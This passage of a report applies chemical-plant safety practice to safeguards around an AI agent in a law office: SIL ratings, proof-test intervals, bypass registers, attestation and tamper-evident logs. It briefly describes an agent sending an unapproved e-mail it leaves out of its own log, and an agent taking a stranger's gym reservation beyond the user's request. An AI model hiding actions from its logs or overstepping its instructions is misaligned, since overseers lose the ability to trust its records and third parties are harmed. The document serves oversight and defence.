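- Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a catalogue entry, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

The IET expected the series to be published in 2026, but it does not seem to have come out by early December, so an office cannot yet claim to meet it.

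The drafts may also affect safeguards too weak for any SIL. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, reports that some people oppose strict rules for risk reduction below SIL 1. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, has seen developers "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann proposes managing requirements and versions properly and proving that the concept is valid, and the working group was moving toward that approach. Most of a law office's safeguards fall in this range, so such rules would be more useful to it than another set of requirements for SIL 3.

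### Which layers could claim SIL 1 or 2 today

The table assumes that each safeguard runs outside the agent's control.

| Layer | Could it claim SIL 1 or 2? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit in a robot's safety controller | Yes, up to SIL 2 | It measures a simple quantity on dedicated hardware, and its maker publishes a failure rate |
| Small purpose-built gate that accepts only case and contact numbers | SIL 1, perhaps SIL 2 | Engineers can check every input, but an assessor must also review the hardware and the development process |
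| Recipient list on an ordinary mail server | No | Nobody built the server's software under a safety standard, and updates keep changing it |
| Container or virtual machine on an ordinary operating system | No | The software that enforces the isolation is too large to check completely |
| Bank's daily cap | Not by the office | The office cannot inspect the bank's system or control changes to it |
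| Model judge | No | Existing methods cannot limit its systematic faults, and tests cover only a sample of its inputs |
| Colleague who approves messages | Not applicable | SILs grade automatic functions, not people |

A layer without a SIL can still reduce risk, and the office can count that reduction in its calculation. The purpose-built gate is the most promising candidate for a SIL in an office, but a dozen lawyers are unlikely to pay for an assessment themselves. A vendor could have the device assessed once and sell it to hundreds of offices. Each office would then only have to check its own contact lists, which the assessor would not have seen, and keep the agent from sending files by any other route.

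## Checking safeguards when no outsider may look

A certificate describes a gate as it was on the day of assessment. Later, an update may reset the gate, a colleague may switch it off to clear a backlog, or a new model may make mistakes that nobody tested the gate against. Chemical plants have routines for catching such changes, and a law office can run all of them on its own premises, but showing an outsider that it has done so is harder.

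### The interval between proof tests

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, show how the time between proof tests affects a safeguard's PFD. If a device fails silently at a steady rate λ, the chance that it has failed by a time *t* after the last test is

*1 − e^(−λt)*

which is close to λt as long as λt is below about 0.1. The chance climbs from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, where T is the interval between them. On average it is half of that:

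*average PFD ≈ λT/2*

Green and Bell's example is a shut-off with 1.6 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 71 years. If the crew tests it every year, its average PFD is 0.007, which is in the SIL 2 band. If they test it every two years, the average rises to 0.014 and the same equipment reaches only SIL 1.

For the law office, λ is the rate at which something silently disables the rule gate, since the gate does not physically wear out. If that happens once every two years, the gate is off about 2 percent of the time with a monthly test and about 0.5 percent with a weekly test. The gate also misses some wrong addresses when it is on. An overflow at a plant would reveal a broken shut-off, but a misdirected file often goes unnoticed, so the gate may stay off until the next test.

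The formula assumes a steady failure rate, which fits software less well. People are more likely to switch a gate off on a busy night, and updates arrive in batches. An extra test right after an update is therefore more useful than one on an ordinary day.

Tests can also miss faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons: some parts cannot survive a test, some tests would expose workers to other dangers, and some methods do not reach every kind of failure. If a frequent test finds a share *c* of the faults and a rarer, complete test finds the rest, the average becomes

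*average PFD ≈ cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2*

where T₁ is the interval between the frequent tests and T₂ the interval between the complete ones. Suppose the office's weekly test finds 90 percent of the faults that disable the gate, and a complete test once a year finds the others:

*0.9 × 0.5 × (1/52)/2 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.004 + 0.025 = 0.029*

Nearly all of the total comes from the 10% of faults that the short weekly test cannot find. Running that test daily would lower the total only to 0.026, while running the complete test monthly would lower it to 0.006.

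### Staged dangerous requests

For the weekly test, a scheduled program can use the agent's account to send an invented file to a mailbox that the office owns but has not put on any approved list. The mail server should refuse the message, and nothing should arrive. As in the network tests, the program must also send a permitted message and check that it arrives. The model takes no part in this test, so the result does not depend on whether it makes a mistake that day. No client data leaves the office even if the gate fails.

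The complete test should try every route out of the office, including scripts and webmail, and use new cases each time. A claim about the gate's miss rate requires hundreds of varied tests, as calculated earlier.

Green and Bell want the record of a test to include who did it, what they found, how they left the equipment, and whether the function would have worked if it had been needed. It is easy to leave out the state in which the tester found the gate. If somebody finds the gate off, switches it on and writes "pass", the office won't be able to estimate λ from its records. With good records, it can divide the number of dangerous failures by the total device-years. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices ran for ten years and had 14 dangerous failures, or one per 536 device-years. They advise against this simple method when there are fewer than ten failures, so an office with one gate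 would have to combine its records with those of other offices.

### A record of every disabled safeguard

Plants sometimes have to disable a safeguard, such as when they repair it. Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) requires a signed permit with a time limit, a visible tag on the disabled device, and an entry in a register that everyone in the control room can read. Somebody must check afterwards that the protection is working again. After 72 hours, the company treats the bypass as a change to the plant. Nobody may bypass a protection in abnormal conditions just to keep production going.

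According to a clause of IEC 61511 quoted by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found other measures that reduce the risk enough. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018) says that time pressure can put the people who issue permits in a "seems OK to proceed" frame of mind.

In the law office, the mail server can automatically add an entry to the register whenever somebody switches the recipient list off, and require a name, a reason and an end time. While the list is off, the agent should be able to draft messages but not send them. Chevron's rule on abnormal conditions matters most on the night before a filing deadline, when a gate that blocks too much is most annoying and a tired lawyer is most likely to overlook a wrong address.

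The register should include small bypasses too. For example, a lawyer who clicks "don't ask again" on an approval prompt has disabled a safeguard indefinitely.

### Retesting after a change

A regulation from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, sets out what chemical plants must do before they change chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. They must state the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who authorises it, and update the operating procedures. "Replacements in kind" are exempt.

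A new hard disk with the same files is a replacement in kind, but a model with new weights or a more heavily compressed copy of the old model is not, even if the name stays the same, because it can give different answers. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends that the record of each run identify the model, the tool descriptions and the version of every control, so that an auditor can compare them with the documented ones. The office can do this with hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. A file's hash changes if anybody alters the file. A program outside the agent's control can then block the agent from starting until a new version has passed its tests.

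| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or recompressed model | How often the agent errs, and whether the judge misses the same errors | The count of wrong addresses and the tests of the judge |
| New tool | The routes out of the office | Forbidden requests through the new tool |
| New rule or contact | Which messages the gate blocks | The complete check of the gate, if it is small enough, or fresh cases |
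| Operating system update | Accounts and network settings | One forbidden and one permitted connection from the agent's account |

All of these tests can run without data leaving the premises, and much of the paperwork could still go to an outsider. HSE inspectors expect plant operators to show how often they test, how they chose that interval, and an example of their testing and modification procedures. A law office's versions of these documents need not mention a client.

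OSHA also requires an audit at least every three years by somebody who knows the process. Employers cannot withhold information that auditors need by calling it a trade secret, but they may ask for a confidentiality agreement. The law office has less freedom to show its logs to an auditor because the secrets in them belong to its clients.

### Proof of which program is running

An insurer or a large client may want better evidence than the office's word that its gate is on, and remote attestation can provide it. The processor loads the gate into a sealed area, calculates a hash of it, and signs the hash with a key protected by the hardware. The insurer calculates the hash of the approved version and compares the two. If they match and the signature traces back to the hardware's maker, the insurer knows which program started and doesn't need to see any client files.

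In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw agents on machines rented from AWS. Their signed report also covers the user's request and the agent's response, so it shows that a particular response went through the guardrail. The checks caught all 210 of their attempts to alter the guardrail, the report or the response. Producing a response or checking it took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary machine. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for one that could run the agent without attestation.

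Jin and colleagues stress that attesting a guardrail does not prove safety. In their tests, one of the attested guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe text. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for ways past it. For the law office, attesting the gate also does not show that every message passes through it, unless the attested program controls the only outgoing connection.

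A report reveals only the software version, the time of the report and usually something that identifies the machine. A report that covers individual messages reveals slightly more, because plain hashes don't hide guessable data. Anyone with a list of likely addresses, for example, can hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the data before hashing prevents this.

The weak point for a local agent is its hardware assumptions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model (2026)* notes that the strength of the evidence depends on how the sealed area works, whether the list of approved versions is up to date, and how far the checker trusts the hardware vendor. Jin and colleagues trusted AWS, which held the machine and had no interest in cheating. In the law office, the party the insurer wants to check owns the machine. Sakurai (2026) explains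 in *TEE Anchor* that attestation is weaker where somebody hostile has physical access to the machine. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the chipmaker AMD puts physical attacks out of scope for its protected virtual machines and plans no mitigation. Attestation is therefore good evidence against carelessness and remote tampering, but much poorer evidence against tampering by a determined owner.

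### Logs that stay sealed until an incident

The office can keep a full log and let an outsider read part of it only after something has gone wrong. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. *aiAuthZ* uses such a chain and can also erase the content of old entries without breaking it, which suits an office that has to delete client data. But an administrator could rewrite the whole log and recalculate every hash. This would be detectable only if someone outside the office held an earlier hash, so the office could send its latest one to the insurer every evening. The hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the clients.

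*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the entries and can disclose them one at a time, so the office could open the record of one misdirected file without revealing the rest. *Mandato* (2026) stores a hash in place of a sensitive value. The office can reveal the value later, and an auditor can check it against the hash.

A log can be free of tampering and still leave things out. Zhao proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two e-mails, both approved. In the other, it also sends a third, unapproved e-mail and does not record it. The two logs are identical, so no test of the log can tell the histories apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* says that auditors can check completeness as well as integrity, but they can do so only for calls that reach its log. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a hash chain on an agent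 program's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that program exposed all 28.

Zhao proposes a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes. In one hypothetical case, a firm claims that a person approves every outgoing e-mail. The agent's log passes every check and lists three e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao calls the case undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

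Another e-mail in the example has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the separate server that grants permissions. If that server's log is complete, this one message disproves the firm's claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the firm has to show that no message is missing.

The law office has a second record on its mail server. But Zhao assumes that a different team runs the gateway, and in an office of a dozen lawyers one person may manage both machines. To an outsider, both logs would then come from the same person. An outside mail provider would be a better source for the second record, and it already handles the messages. As a further precaution, Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest copying the agent's actions to a separate monitor through a one-way channel, so that the agent cannot alter the record.

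Sealed logs need no special hardware, but they depend on the machine having recorded events accurately at the time and on nobody having lost the disk or the key. Opening an entry exposes its contents, so the office still needs the client's consent or a legal duty to disclose them.

### Counts of blocked actions

Organisations disclose the least when they share only counts of near misses. Lu and Bengio argue that no single organisation or country sees enough near misses to identify every new risk. They want common formats that would let trusted bodies combine evidence without exposing confidential details, but they do not test such a scheme.

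The law office's quarterly report might list 1,250 files sent, three real messages blocked, and 13 staged requests, all blocked. At ten wrong addresses a year, a quarter has about an 8 percent chance of having none, so a report of zero real blocks could mean that there were no wrong addresses or that the gate was off. The 13 blocked tests show that the gate was on at least those 13 times.

Even counts can reveal confidential information. If the office reported daily, a competitor might infer from a burst of blocked messages in the week of a takeover which firm was working on it. Quarterly totals avoid most of this risk. The bigger weakness is that the office can report any number it likes. An attested gate could sign its own counts, but they would then depend on the same hardware assumptions as attestation.

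### When the owner is the risk

Proof tests and registers work when the owner wants the safeguards to work. But an owner can remove any safeguard from their own machine, and people can strip the safety training from open-weight models.

Whether this concerns anybody else depends on who would be harmed. Someone whose agent sorts family photographs risks mainly those photographs, and can reasonably decide how careful to be. The law office's mistakes harm its clients. Even a well-meaning private owner can harm a stranger, as in the Australian gym case. The user had asked only whether the agent could move him up the list, but a stranger lost a reservation, and the agent could not restore it when the user told it to. Lu and Bengio cite ABC News for this case, a firmer source than the newsletter mentioned earlier.

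| Task | Office with an internal auditor | Person with a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Proof tests | The auditor chooses the cases and reads the results | A scheduled program runs them, and the owner reads the results |
| Disabling a safeguard | The auditor countersigns | The owner decides alone, though a timer can switch it back on |
| Reading the log | The auditor can, under the office's duty of secrecy | Only the owner can |
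| New versions | The auditor keeps the list of tested ones | The owner can approve an untested one |

A partner who does not use the agent could be the auditor, with a technician's help, as long as that partner does not report to the person who runs the agent. This keeps every file inside the office and still prevents a tired lawyer from turning the gate off alone. It would not help if all the partners wanted the gate off.

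The laptop owner can at least work from an ordinary account and keep the administrator password on paper, so that the agent cannot use the password and the owner cannot disable a safeguard by accident. Outsiders cannot rely on the owner doing this, but they can protect themselves. An insurer can make cover conditional on test records, and a gym can fix its booking system without any evidence from the owner.

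### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to assign competent people to oversee the systems.

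None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had come out by October.

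An agent that handles a law office's e-mail is probably not high-risk. It might become high-risk if the office used it to rank job applicants, since employment is one of the listed areas. Whatever the risk class, organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it (Data Protection Report, 2026). The Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so the owner of a private laptop has none of these duties.

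The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is relevant if an agent controls something like a robot arm. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, who must design control systems to record which versions of the safety software are loaded after the sale and keep that record for five years. The record is close to the version list an office needs for its agent. An owner who substantially modifies a machine can take on the manufacturer's duties.

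The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects that cause injury, damage property or destroy private data, even if they were not negligent. Leaking a memorandum is not one of these harms, so a client would have to sue the law office for breach of confidence or professional negligence. A business can count as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and then puts it into service, which could include retraining an open-weight model. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they refuse, so a business that counts as a manufacturer has a strong reason to keep its test records.
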